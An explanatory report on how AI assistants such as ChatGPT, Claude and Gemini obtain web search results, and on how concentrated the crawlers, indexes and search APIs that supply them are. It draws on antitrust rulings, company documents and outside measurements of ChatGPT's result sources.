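# Concentration in the Search Indexes and Web Crawlers That Supply AI Assistants

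## How does an AI assistant get information from the web?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, which produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, most of it from public web pages. For information that is newer than that text, or too obscure for the model to reproduce reliably, the assistant searches the web and the model writes its answer from the results.

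An AI assistant's web search depends on a web index, a searchable database of pages. A program called a crawler fills the index by automatically visiting web pages and copying them. Few companies keep a large index, and many assistants use one that belongs to another company.

In a July 2026 decision on Google's search data, the European Commission described chatbots as having a dual architecture, in which a language model generates the text and a separate search component checks the current state of the web, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. The Commission saw no difference between that component and a traditional search engine, since both crawl and index the web, process queries, and retrieve and rank pages. Different companies can own the two components, so a company that trains a first-rate model may still rent its search from another.

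### Crawling, indexing and ranking

Google's search engine works by crawling, indexing and serving pages. Its crawler, Googlebot, discovers pages and downloads their text, images and video. Indexing software then analyses each copy, identifies the main version among near-identical pages, and stores the result. To serve results for a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by likely usefulness, with the user's location and device among the factors. Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any particular page, so a page can be on the open web for years without entering the index.

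When a query arrives, a search engine searches its stored copy of the web rather than the live web. That copy is as old as the crawler's last visit.

A company without its own index can buy results through a search API, which lets its software send queries to a supplier and get results back. Anthropic charges developers who build on Claude $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of processing the text. Google bills each search query separately for its Gemini 3 models, so a prompt that triggers two searches costs twice as much in search fees as a prompt that triggers one.

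Syndication is a licence under which one search company shows or uses another's results. According to PPC Land's account of the Commission's reasoning, most of Google's challengers, including chatbots, depend on it at least partly. Results scraping is the unlicensed alternative, in which a company uses software to send queries to a search engine's public site and copy the results pages, often to resell them. The trade is established enough that Alphabet, Google's parent, told the Commission it had used scrapers' prices as one reference point when pricing its own search data. With either method, the company relies on pages that another company has crawled and ranked.

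### One question, step by step

Suppose a parent asks an assistant, "Is there a recall on the Lumo 3 baby monitor this week?" (The product is invented.) The model's training data ended months ago, so the model first outputs a search request in a format the surrounding software recognises, and the software runs the search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and scores, and facts about a product or organisation that may have changed, and whenever the user asks it to look something up. It responds directly to greetings and to questions about mathematics or settled facts.

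The query in the request is rarely the user's own sentence. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, based on the first results, send another provider "CHS-114 conference 2025". The user's approximate location and saved preferences can also affect the wording. The parent's question might become "Lumo 3 baby monitor recall December 2026".

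The supplier then looks up the query in its index, ranks the matches and returns a short list. In Claude's case, each entry contains an address, a title, a date and some of the page's content. The list may differ from the one a person would see on the same company's search page. In its 2025 ruling on antitrust remedies, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google supplies its Gemini models with search results through a system called FastSearch. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Google Search, which makes it faster but lowers the quality of its results.

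The software adds these results, as pages or extracts, to the model's input beside the question so that the model can base its answer on them. Engineers call this grounding. It reduces invented facts, but it also passes on the supplier's mistakes. The US District Court cited testimony that AI products treat search results as fact, and that the quality of the results therefore directly affects the quality of the answer.

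If the extracts are not enough, the model can request a whole page. OpenAI's *Web search* describes one action for opening a page and another for finding a passage within it. The model often receives a stored copy of the page. Google's *URL context*, a page-reading tool for Gemini, tries an internal cache first and visits the live page only if the cache lacks it. By default, AWS's *Web Search* serves both search results and page texts from a snapshot inside Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that the returned text may not be the latest version.

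*Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, an engineer's article for Classmethod, describes Claude giving outdated limits for the office chat program Slack. Claude repeatedly gave the limits as 101 rows and 10,000 characters and linked to the correct official page, which by then listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The engineer thought the most likely cause was an old cached copy of the page. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that an answer can be wrong even when it cites the correct page.

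Anthropic also restricts Claude to fetching web addresses that the user has supplied or that have appeared in earlier results, to stop it from leaking private data through made-up addresses. Unless the parent pastes in a link, Claude can open the manufacturer's notice only if the search has returned it or a fetched page links to it.

The model may repeat the cycle. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches and a comparison ten or more. The model then writes its answer with citations, usually citing fewer pages than it consulted. OpenAI tells users that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

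A web search can miss a recent product recall. If the safety regulator posts a notice this morning and the crawler doesn't visit until tomorrow, a search today will run normally but return last year's reviews, or nothing. Anthropic's system treats a search with no matches as a success and returns an empty list. It returns an error only when there is a technical failure. The model therefore can't distinguish a product that hasn't been recalled from one whose recall isn't in the index yet, and it may well tell a parent asking about the product that there is no recall.

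### Training and retrieval

The search described above is retrieval, in which web content enters the answer when the user asks the question. Web content can also reach an assistant through training, in which developers expose an untrained model to vast amounts of text and adjust its billions of parameters until its predictions reflect that text. The result is a set of numbers, so no one can look up, correct or delete a particular page in it. The US District Court found that models reproduce frequently seen facts with reasonable accuracy, are less accurate on little-known ones, and may produce probable but false statements where they lack information. Updating the model means training it again on newer data, which is expensive and takes weeks or months.

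Errors therefore appear and disappear at different speeds in the two routes. If a false claim about the baby monitor gets into the training data, it can persist until the developer retrains the model. If the same claim gets into an index, it can appear in answers the same day and disappear just as quickly once the supplier drops the page. An outage at the supplier cuts off retrieval immediately but does not affect what the model learned in training. A model without access to search will still generate the most satisfying response it can, according to testimony that the court cited, and the reader may not notice the difference.

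Some web crawls also supply both training and retrieval. One of Google's training collections for Gemini comes from a repository of pages visited by Googlebot, the crawler that supplies Google Search. An internal Google document described Common Crawl, the public archive that many other developers use, as much smaller. If a website allows both of OpenAI's automatic crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for training and search.

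### Why companies crawl, and what robots.txt can enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic each give their crawlers separate names according to purpose, so that a website can accept one and refuse another.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | If a website refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | The refusal signals that the company should leave the site's content out of training; Anthropic applies this to future material |
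| Search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | ChatGPT's search answers leave the site out, except as a plain link; Claude's may show it less often or less accurately |
| A user's request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Claude cannot retrieve the page; OpenAI may fetch it anyway |

Training accounted for 80 percent of AI crawling over twelve months, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), compared with 18 percent for search and 2 percent for users' requests. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and sells them tools for charging crawlers. It classified crawlers by purpose using operators' disclosures and industry sources. Its list of AI-only crawlers leaves out Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, which fill indexes that assistants use, so the search figure probably understates the crawling behind assistants' answers.

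Cloudflare notes that Google and Microsoft rely on unified crawlers, usually called mixed-use crawlers, which copy pages for both search and AI. A site that blocks such a crawler to avoid one use also loses the other.

Website owners use robots.txt, a plain text file, to list crawlers by name and ask each to visit only certain parts of the site. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that after OpenAI published instructions for blocking its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, the number of sites with a rule for it rose from zero to almost 125,000 within the month and to 578,000 by November. In September 2026, 13 percent of a sample of 668,523 websites had such rules, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

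A robots.txt file is a request that crawler operators can choose to ignore. It cannot verify a visitor's identity, so an impostor can use a reputable crawler's name. Reputable operators also differ in what they promise. Anthropic says that all its bots obey robots.txt, including the one that acts on a user's request. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI withdrew a similar statement about ChatGPT-User in December 2025. OpenAI's position is that a person, not a program, triggers those visits. A new rule does not remove copies that a crawler has already taken. OpenAI estimates that changes take effect for search in about 24 hours.

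A site that wants to keep out all crawlers, including those that ignore robots.txt, needs a login or a firewall. But firewalls can also block welcome crawlers by accident. OpenAI warns advertisers that protection services such as Cloudflare and Akamai can do this to its crawlers, so a business may be missing from ChatGPT's results even though its robots.txt file allows them.

### Where concentration can arise

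Between the recall notice and the parent's screen, then, the information passes through several hands:

website's admission rules → crawler → index → search API or reseller → assistant

A page that is lost at one stage is unavailable at every later stage. A few companies can come to dominate each stage, for reasons specific to that stage.

The Commission observed that many large websites save bandwidth by admitting only a handful of crawlers, but that nearly all admit Google's because they need to stay in its index. Crawling the whole web is also expensive, and companies that started first have an advantage. Googlebot accounted for 39 percent of the AI and search crawling that Cloudflare measured in July 2025.

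A company can have its own search index and still need a supplier for some of its results. PPC Land reports that one company, which the Commission does not name, is building a search engine to serve about 80 percent of its traffic from its own index and the rest with syndicated results.

The API layer is the hardest to see from outside. Microsoft's *Web search* specifies that a developer who turns on web search for an OpenAI model in Microsoft's Azure cloud gets results from Bing, so the choice of cloud also determines the index. Resellers and scrapers can add more brand names without adding indexes. If three search APIs all copy their results from one engine, a recall notice missing from that engine's results will be missing from all three.

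The last step is the assistant, where concentration depends on how many people use each one. The US District Court found that ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2024. When OpenAI changes a supplier or adjusts how it ranks results, it changes the sources behind a very large number of answers.

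## Whose indexes do today's assistants use?

In most documented cases, Western AI assistants search the web through one or more of four indexes: Google's, Microsoft's Bing, Brave's and OpenAI's. Google and Microsoft supply their own assistants, and results from both also reach ChatGPT. Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser and search engine, sells access to its index to other AI companies. OpenAI has built an index for ChatGPT but still uses other companies' results alongside it.

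The evidence for these links varies in quality. Some companies state publicly whose search they use. Others disclose it in a subprocessor list, which names the contractors that handle customers' data for them. The Google antitrust trial produced sworn testimony about OpenAI's plans. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer the supplier from labels in the data that an assistant sends to the browser or by comparing its sources with search engines' results.

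| Assistant | Source of web results | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, AI Overviews, AI Mode | Google | Company documents; court ruling for Gemini |
| Microsoft Copilot | Bing | Company statement |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own index | Court testimony; outside measurement |
| ChatGPT | Google, through scrapers | Outside measurement |
| ChatGPT | Bing | Statements by OpenAI and Microsoft; outside measurement |
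| Claude | Brave; also TurboPuffer, a search database whose role is undisclosed | Subprocessor list; outside test for Brave |
| Mistral's Le Chat | Brave | Statement by a Brave executive |
| Perplexity | Brave, possibly among others | Older press report |
| Meta AI | Brave and Meta's own crawling | Older press report |
| Siri with Gemini | Unconfirmed | Accounts of the deal cover only the language model |
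| Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen | Unconfirmed | An outside overview covers only the language models |

### Google, Microsoft and Apple

Google's products are the simplest case because they use Google's own search systems. AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put generated answers on Google's search pages, are parts of Google Search, and the US District Court found that Gemini uses Google's FastSearch. According to PPC Land, outside developers can have Gemini search by turning on a tool called google_search when they send a prompt.

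Microsoft tells users that Copilot Chat writes a short Bing query based on their prompt. Yahoo's answer engine Scout, launched in January 2026, also uses Bing, according to PPC Land (2026).

It is less clear whose index Siri will use. According to *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026), Apple signed a multi-year, multibillion-dollar deal to build Gemini into Siri soon after the US court issued its final judgment against Google in December 2025. The technology analyst Evans (2026) adds that the models will run on Apple's devices and on cloud computers that Apple controls, so Google will not see users' data. Both accounts cover only the language model, which Apple could pair with any index. Google's index is an obvious guess, since Google is already the default search engine on iPhones.

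The same information is missing for Grok and the main Chinese assistants. *Overview of Search, AI/LLM and Maps Providers* (eylenburg, 2026) records that xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) all run their own language models, but this does not establish whose index each one searches. An assistant's model and index can come from different companies. Brave's assistant, Ask Brave, for example, combines a model based on Alibaba's Qwen with Brave's own index.

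### Claude and Brave's other customers

Anthropic added Brave Search to its subprocessor list on March 19, 2025, just as Claude gained web search. In *Anthropic Trust Center*, the software developer Willison (2025) tested whether Claude used Brave by asking it to search for pelican facts. Claude searched for "Interesting pelican facts", and its ten citations exactly matched Brave's results for that phrase.

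Brave was still on the list in July 2026, according to a copy archived by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. Anthropic lists both Brave and TurboPuffer for web search, Brave for all its products and TurboPuffer for all except Claude for Government. TurboPuffer is a database that can search text by its wording or by similarity of meaning. Anthropic added it to the list on May 6, 2026, according to *What is turbopuffer?*, a note by the marketing agency Xponent21. Anthropic has not said what it uses TurboPuffer for. It might use it to store its own collection of web pages, to reorder results from Brave, or for some other feature. An index of its own is plausible because Anthropic runs a search crawler, Claude-SearchBot.

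Anthropic's own list of subprocessors is much stronger evidence of Brave's role than the statistic marketing guides often cite, an 86.7 percent overlap between Claude's citations and Brave's top results. Xponent21's *Anthropic Lists Two Web-Search Subprocessors Behind Claude* (2026) traced that figure to 15 data points from the launch of Claude's web search.

The evidence for Perplexity and Meta is older. When Perplexity was nearing a $9 billion valuation, The Information reported that Brave sold access to its index to Perplexity, Meta, Mistral and the AI company Cohere. Meta was also crawling and indexing the web for Meta AI, so it may rely on Brave less now. In 2026, Brave's head of search advertising named Mistral, Cohere and the data company Snowflake as major customers, according to MediaPost, but declined to give exact query numbers.

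Brave (2026) says it supplies most of the top ten language models with search data and is the only search index behind some of them. Microsoft says in a February 2026 post, *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web*, that it supplies nearly every major AI assistant. Both claims can be true, because an assistant can use several suppliers. But neither company lists all its customers or says what share of each customer's searches it handles, and both are selling the product they describe.

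### The Peec investigation of ChatGPT

The most detailed account of ChatGPT's suppliers is Rudzki's *ChatGPT built its own search index*, from September 2026. Rudzki works for Peec AI, which sells tools for monitoring how brands appear in AI answers. Peec's customers have an obvious interest in Rudzki's finding that a good position in Bing or Google does not guarantee one in ChatGPT.

While ChatGPT generates an answer, OpenAI's servers send the browser a stream of data, some of which never appears on the screen. From May 21 to July 21, 2026, this stream included a field called result_source, which labelled the origin of each web result. Rudzki found four values:

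- **Labrador**, which Rudzki identifies as OpenAI's own index.
- **Bright**, very likely the company Bright Data, which copies Google's web results and, separately, business listings from Google Maps.
- **Oxylabs**, another scraping company, which copies Google results for news.
- **SERP**, the industry's abbreviation for a search engine results page, a third scraping channel whose operator Rudzki does not identify.

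Labrador is a set of indexes. Besides the general web index, Rudzki found separate ones for PDFs, YouTube, arXiv, Wikipedia, local businesses, finance, law, medicine, shopping and images. News has three tiers, for the last day, the last seven days and everything older. The entries contain a page's full text, publication date and crawl date.

OpenAI was also testing how far it could rely on its own index for shopping. In mid-August, 8 percent of chats were in an experiment named "prefer-index-over-serp-v3", which suggests that OpenAI was trying to replace scraped results with its own. At least five shopping experiments were running on September 2. Rudzki doesn't report the results of these experiments.

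Rudzki also cites OpenAI's job advertisements, which are weaker evidence. One is for an engineer to design and run indexing systems, which is consistent with work on a search index. Another describes databases that hold exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data, but these support all of OpenAI's products, so their scale indicates little about the size of a web index.

Malte Landwehr, a colleague of Rudzki's, tested whether ChatGPT's searches still reach Google. He chose a website with no visitors from search and, on particular days, asked ChatGPT and no other service about it. On those days, Google Search Console, which shows owners how their sites perform in Google's results, recorded a spike for the site. This is good evidence that something was querying Google on ChatGPT's behalf. The test doesn't show whether that was a scraper or a licensed connection, and because it covered only one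 site, it doesn't show how often ChatGPT does this.

Rudzki counts eight outside sources: Bright, Oxylabs, SERP, Yelp, TripAdvisor, Web IQ (Microsoft's search service for AI) and two unnamed channels. These are not all independent indexes, because Bright and Oxylabs both copy Google and one of the unnamed channels leads to Google Maps.

Rudzki's investigation also reports no sample size for the field and no share of results for each value. The labels are internal names that OpenAI has never explained, so their meaning is an inference. The field disappeared on July 21, so nobody can now repeat the observation.

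### How much each source contributes

Other researchers recorded the field before it disappeared, and the proportions come from their work. *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), by the digital-marketing consultancy RESONEO, is the largest study of everyday accounts. It covered 1,249 answers from July, 760 of which carried the label.

RESONEO sent the same queries to Google and Bing to identify Bright's source. One in three of Bright's addresses appeared on Google's first page, compared with one in twenty on Bing's. When a page appeared in both Bright's and Google's results, the titles matched character for character nine times out of ten, including where Google had cut them short. RESONEO also found Bright Data's name in the code of ChatGPT's product listings, which strengthens Rudzki's identification.

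The proportions depend heavily on the type of account. On free accounts in the fast mode, 63.6 percent of labelled search results came from Labrador and 34.7 percent from Bright. On paid accounts in the slower "thinking" mode, 74.6 percent came from Bright and 23.6 percent from Labrador. Half of the questions in this batch were about news, which raised Google's share on free accounts. Free accounts got nearly all their results from Labrador for stable facts, but about half from Google for facts that change within the day, such as last night's score.

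The consultancy repeated the exercise in August, after OpenAI had given free users a "Think" button. By then it had to identify each result's source from the format of the title and extract, a method it estimates is about 98 percent accurate. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT’s retrieval stack*, by RESONEO's co-founder, reports that free users who clicked the button got 74.7 percent of their results from Labrador and 25.3 percent from scraped Google. For paid users in thinking mode, the shares were nearly reversed, with 24.7 percent from Labrador and 75.3 percent from Google. The co-founder attributes the difference to cost, since OpenAI must pay a scraper for Google's results but can search its own index without paying anyone else.

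Two smaller investigations fit this pattern. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* describes a test in which Chris Green ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each. Labrador was the main source in 88.1 percent of the 9,946 completed runs and Bright in 9.9 percent. The main source changed between runs for 11.6 percent of prompts, so a single run can mislead. Suganthan Mohanadasan examined two days of traffic from one paid account and found that Bright played a larger role. Green cautions in *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?* that his sessions all ran through Bright Data and may not represent ordinary users.

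Labrador could be OpenAI's own index or Bing under another name. RESONEO argues against Bing because Bing never displays a title longer than 75 characters, while 24 percent of Labrador's titles exceed that. Only 1.5 percent of Labrador's addresses appeared in Bing's top 20 for the same queries. These findings rule out a copy of Bing's public results pages, but they are weaker evidence against a private feed from Microsoft, which could include full titles and rank pages differently.

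Evidence about crawling is more direct. On one section of a site belonging to Oncrawl, a company that makes website analysis tools, Labrador's extracts followed visits by OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, within a few days. But the same crawler made almost no visits to RESONEO's own test pages while the index kept returning results, and RESONEO's co-founder wrote in the later article that they did not know which crawler fills it.

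Labrador also gets some of its content without crawling. RESONEO found that publishers with agreements can send articles straight to OpenAI, and that Wikipedia and Reddit content arrives as bulk copies. A Wikipedia page that people edit several times a day was labeled with an OpenAI crawl date two months old. For ordinary web pages, Labrador gives the model the title and the first 200 or so characters, whatever the user asked. A parent who uses a free account to ask about the baby monitor might therefore get an answer based on the first lines of the recall notice, without the list of affected serial numbers further down.

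### What OpenAI and Microsoft confirm

OpenAI has confirmed parts of this account. The head of ChatGPT testified in the Google trial that the company was building its own index, and OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT "sometimes partners with other search providers". OpenAI has not documented Labrador or the three scraping channels.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT may send search queries from business accounts to Bing after removing anything that identifies the user. ChatGPT for Healthcare does not use Bing for web search.

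OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, updated in July 2026, includes no search suppliers, possibly because OpenAI doesn't regard an anonymous query as customer data. Microsoft appears only as a cloud infrastructure provider. A supplier's absence from such a list is weak evidence that a company does not use it.

Microsoft says plainly that it supplies ChatGPT. When it launched Web IQ on June 2, 2026, Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* named ChatGPT and Copilot among the products already running on the same infrastructure. Web IQ uses Bing's crawling and index, but Microsoft rebuilt the retrieval system for AI. It can return short passages with their sources instead of a list of documents, so the model has less text to process. It also searches mainly by meaning. Software converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, then looks for passages whose numbers are close to the query's.

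Web IQ is now generally available through Microsoft's Azure cloud for $7 per 1,000 web searches. Microsoft still says ChatGPT relies on the platform "every day", which establishes a current connection but not how much ChatGPT uses it.

Outside measurements suggest that the connection to Bing is concentrated in business accounts. RESONEO never saw a result labelled Bing on its accounts. But in June 2026 Jérôme Salomon of Oncrawl found the label on 93.7 percent of the sources on a Team (business) account and on none of those on a free account the same day. Mohanadasan also lists Bing as a fifth value of the field, so Rudzki's list of four is incomplete. Rudzki reports signs of Bing in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature for long investigations.

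Bing may once have had a larger role in ChatGPT's search. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Search Is Powered By Bing's Index & More* quotes OpenAI's vice president of engineering, who said ChatGPT's search uses several services and that Bing is "an important one". It also cites one website owner who inferred from server logs that Bing's index handled most searches. Guides that still treat ChatGPT as a Bing product may have been right about an earlier version.

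### Companies that sell search to AI developers

Many smaller assistants and agents get their results from search APIs, and only some of the companies that sell these APIs own an index. Brave owns one, which it says contains 40 billion pages, with more than 100 million added or refreshed each day. Besides crawling the web, Brave collects data about visited pages from users of its browser who agree to contribute anonymously. It says its index is one of only three large web indexes in the West, along with Google's and Bing's, but this count omits OpenAI's.

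Brave's *The best web search APIs for AI in 2026* describes Brave's own competitors, so it is not a neutral source. Exa has its own index, which it searches by meaning. Brave says Exa's index is a fraction of the size of Brave's and concentrates on text-heavy material such as blogs, papers and news. Tavily combines its own crawler with results from third parties. Firecrawl, which extracts the text of web pages for AI systems, has no index and relies on scraping. SerpApi and Serper resell scraped results, usually Google's.

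Brave adds that many other API providers use its index in the background. If so, a developer who buys from two of them as a precaution may be paying twice for results from one index.

### How concentrated is the supply?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

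Here s₁ is the first supplier's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. A single supplier with the whole market gives an HHI of 100², or 10,000, while four suppliers with 25 percent each give 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of suppliers, the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same HHI. If four suppliers have 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent, the HHI is 7,300 and the effective number is about 1.4, because the three small suppliers hardly reduce the dependence on the large one.

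For ChatGPT alone, RESONEO's August figures show almost the same concentration in both modes, but a different dominant index. Free users who clicked "Think" got 74.7 percent of their results from OpenAI's index and 25.3 percent from Google's, for an HHI of about 6,220. Paid users in thinking mode got 24.7 percent from OpenAI's and 75.3 percent from Google's, for an HHI of about 6,280. The effective number is 1.6 in both cases.

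This example extends the calculation to several assistants. Out of 100 web searches, ChatGPT makes 60, Gemini 25, Copilot 10 and Claude 5. These shares are invented to show the method. The example also assumes that Gemini searches only Google, Copilot only Bing and Claude only Brave. OpenAI doesn't publish how ChatGPT's searches divide between suppliers, so the low case applies the split for free users to all of ChatGPT's searches, and the high case applies the split for paid users.

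| Index owner | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 44.8% | 14.8% |
| Google | 40.2% | 70.2% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% |
| Brave | 5% | 5% |
| **HHI** | **3,748** | **5,270** |
| **Effective number of suppliers** | **2.7** | **1.9** |

The assistants, with shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, have an HHI of 4,350 and an effective number of 2.3. In the low case, the indexes are less concentrated than the assistants because ChatGPT divides its searches between two indexes of similar overall size. In the high case, they are more concentrated because most of ChatGPT's searches go to the company that also supplies Gemini.

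The true figure depends partly on whether one counts answers or pages. RESONEO's co-founder says that more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users are on the free plan, which points towards the low case. But in July a typical paid answer in thinking mode retrieved about 100 pages, compared with 11 for a free answer in the fast mode, so counting pages gives Google much more weight than counting answers.

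Accounting for Microsoft's role in ChatGPT could lower the HHI estimate further. If OpenAI's index, Google and Bing each handled a third of ChatGPT's searches, the HHI would fall to 3,350 and the effective number would rise to 3.0.

Counting scrapers as separate suppliers would distort the result far more. In the high case, 45.2 of the 100 searches reach Google's results through scrapers. Counting these separately from Gemini's 25 would raise the effective number from 1.9 to 3.3, even though all 70 searches still depend on Google's index.

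## Why are there so few large web indexes?

A well-funded start-up can build an index that answers most queries. The remaining queries are much harder, because they depend on obscure pages that the index's owner must find and recognise as useful. Google has a large advantage here because it receives far more queries than anyone else, and advertising has given it the money to keep that lead.

### The cost of crawling and refreshing pages

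Much of the cost of an index is fixed, because its owner has to crawl, process and store the same pages however many queries it receives. Owning an index is therefore cheaper than renting one only at a large volume. If an index cost $70 million a year to run (an invented figure), a developer paying Microsoft's price of $7 per 1,000 searches would need 10 billion searches a year, or about 27 million a day, to break even by owning one. Google estimates from March 2025, cited by the US District Court, were 30 million queries a day for Perplexity and 1.2 billion for ChatGPT. At those volumes, Perplexity would just break even if every query led to one search, while ChatGPT would need only one query in 44 to do so. Large customers probably pay less than the list price, which would raise the break-even volume for both.

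A modest index can cost far less than $70 million. Perplexity built its index for $10 million, and one of its executives testified that making it larger might soon improve quality only "somewhat". Brave took about two years to start serving all its results from its own index.

Google crawls trillions of pages, and a trial exhibit describes how removing duplicates reduces a trillion links to the 100 billion that Google processes for possible indexing. Fetching 100 billion pages once a month would require about 39,000 fetches every second. Brave reports fetching at least 100 million pages a day, and at that minimum rate, one full pass through its 40 billion pages would take 400 days. An index owner therefore has to decide which pages to revisit hourly and which to leave for a year.

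Crawlers waste a lot of work when they choose pages poorly. Metehan Yesilyurt, a colleague of Rudzki at Peec AI, published a test website with a billion pages to see how many ChatGPT's crawler would copy. By early September 2026 it had copied 6 million and was requesting 35,000 more an hour. Google gives pages a spam score to avoid this kind of waste. It also uses measures of quality and popularity, some based on users' behaviour, to decide how often to return to a page. A newcomer can buy the same computers as Google but can't buy its record of what people look for, and many websites block smaller crawlers.

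### How more users lead to better results

That record, called search data, covers what users typed, which results they saw, in what order, and what they clicked. Google uses it to choose pages to crawl, correct spelling and rank results. It can also reveal what an ambiguous query means. The European Commission's July 2026 decision gives the example of "jaguar", which could be the animal or the car, according to PPC Land. If people often type one query, click nothing and then type a similar one, the second is probably a useful suggestion for the next person who types the first.

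The US District Court described a feedback loop. More search data improves the results, and better results attract more users. More users attract more advertisers, whose money pays for further improvements and for placement on phones and browsers. That placement brings in more users, and so more data.

The number of users matters because an engine with few users rarely receives uncommon queries. Suppose people type a certain query 200 times a month across all search engines. An engine with 90 percent of all queries would receive it about 180 times, and an engine with 1 percent would receive it about twice. The small engine would need seven and a half years to receive it as many times as the large one does in a month.

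Suppose two pages compete for the top position. Each searcher clicks one of them, with a 60 percent chance of choosing the better page. The table gives the chance that the better page has received more clicks.

| Engine's share of queries | Period | Clicks recorded | Chance that the better page is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | One month | 180 | More than 99% |
| 1% | One month | 2 | 36% |
| 1% | One year | 24 | 79% |

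The difference hardly matters for a popular query. If people type it 2 million times a month, the small engine still records 20,000 clicks, which is plenty to learn from. The large engine's advantage is therefore mostly in queries that are common enough for it to learn from but too rare for a small rival.

The court found that Google received nine times as many US queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. NavBoost, one of Google's main ranking systems, uses 13 months of queries and clicks, an amount that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. In a sample of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over seven days, 93 percent appeared only on Google, 4.8 percent only on Bing, and about 2 percent on both.

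### Rare, local and recent queries

Uncommon queries, which search engineers call the long tail, together make up much of what people ask. According to a Google document, they account for about a third of all searches and 90 percent of distinct queries. On Bing, more than 38.7 percent of desktop searches over 12 months in 2021 and 2022 were for queries that people had typed fewer than 100 times.

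Witnesses in the Google case spoke of an "80–20 problem". Gabriel Weinberg, the chief executive of the search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that a company can build an index for 80 percent of queries "pretty quickly". The last 20 percent need specific and often obscure sources, and a company that rarely sees such queries may not know those sources exist.

Many local queries belong to the long tail because the right answer changes from place to place. "Best restaurants near me" is effectively a different query in every town. Errors on such queries can drive users away. A Microsoft executive called these errors "extinction events" for Copilot's user base, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), a filing by the governments suing Google.

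Recent events cause a different problem because they can change what a query means. Someone who searches for "us open" in June may want golf, but in September they probably want tennis. A sudden rise in searches is an early sign of such a change. If 50 people search for the Lumo 3 recall in the first hour after the notice appears, the engine with 90 percent of queries receives about 45 of those searches. The engine with 1 percent probably receives none, so its users give it no signal to crawl the manufacturer's site again.

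The court also cited an economic study led by Allcott, whose estimate of the benefit to Bing from Google's data is smaller than the gap in volume might suggest. The study estimated that access to the data would raise the share of Bing users who click a result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. In a more speculative calculation, Bing's market share changed by only about one percent. The court replied that the study covered only desktop computers, where Bing is already a default and close to Google in quality, and that the gain could be larger on mobile. That is plausible, but the study could not test it. A much smaller engine would also have more to gain than Bing, which already has years of its own search data.

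### Default placement and advertising

Most people keep the search engine that comes with their browser or phone. Google has paid Apple, Mozilla, Samsung and others to be the default, and the US District Court found that the contracts it ruled unlawful directed half of all US queries to Google. The court didn't attribute the whole feedback loop to these contracts, since defaults and scale would matter in this market anyway, but it found that the contracts gave Google most of the benefit.

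Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, and Google spent billions of it each year on further distribution deals. A new search engine has fewer users to offer advertisers and less data about which advertisements work. It may also have to get its advertisements from a rival, because only Google and Microsoft supply general text advertisements for search in the United States. DuckDuckGo, for example, uses Microsoft's.

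These payments may also discourage companies that could afford to compete. The US Department of Justice says Apple maintains a web index and continues to invest in it, but Apple still uses Google as Safari's default search engine and receives a share of the revenue. The plaintiffs argued that banning the payments would give Apple a reason to enter the market. Even then, Apple might decide that running a search engine wasn't worth the effort.

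A good index doesn't guarantee a lasting business. Within three years, the search start-up Neeva could answer 60 percent of queries from its own index, but it closed its search engine in 2023.

Default placement and advertising are probably weaker barriers for AI companies than for ordinary search engines. AI companies can sell subscriptions, and investors have been willing to fund their heavy losses. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million daily users without being the default search engine on phones. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that no existing search engine could seriously challenge Google as Safari's default search engine, but that AI companies might if they had larger indexes.

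### OpenAI's attempt to become independent

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave the most detailed evidence of what a new index requires when he testified in April 2025. He said OpenAI had found "significant quality issues" with an outside search supplier, which he did not name but Fortune understood to be Bing. OpenAI decided to build its own index and initially aimed to answer 80 percent of queries from it, because that was much more achievable than answering all of them.

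OpenAI also asked Google for help in July 2024, according to testimony by Turley that The Information reported. In an email shown at the trial, OpenAI said that access to Google's search API would help it build a better product. Google declined in August, saying that the arrangement would involve too many competitors, according to Business Standard. Google had, however, agreed to supply Meta, another large AI developer, with a search API for grounding its models. OpenAI later used scraped Google results, which looks like a way around the refusal.

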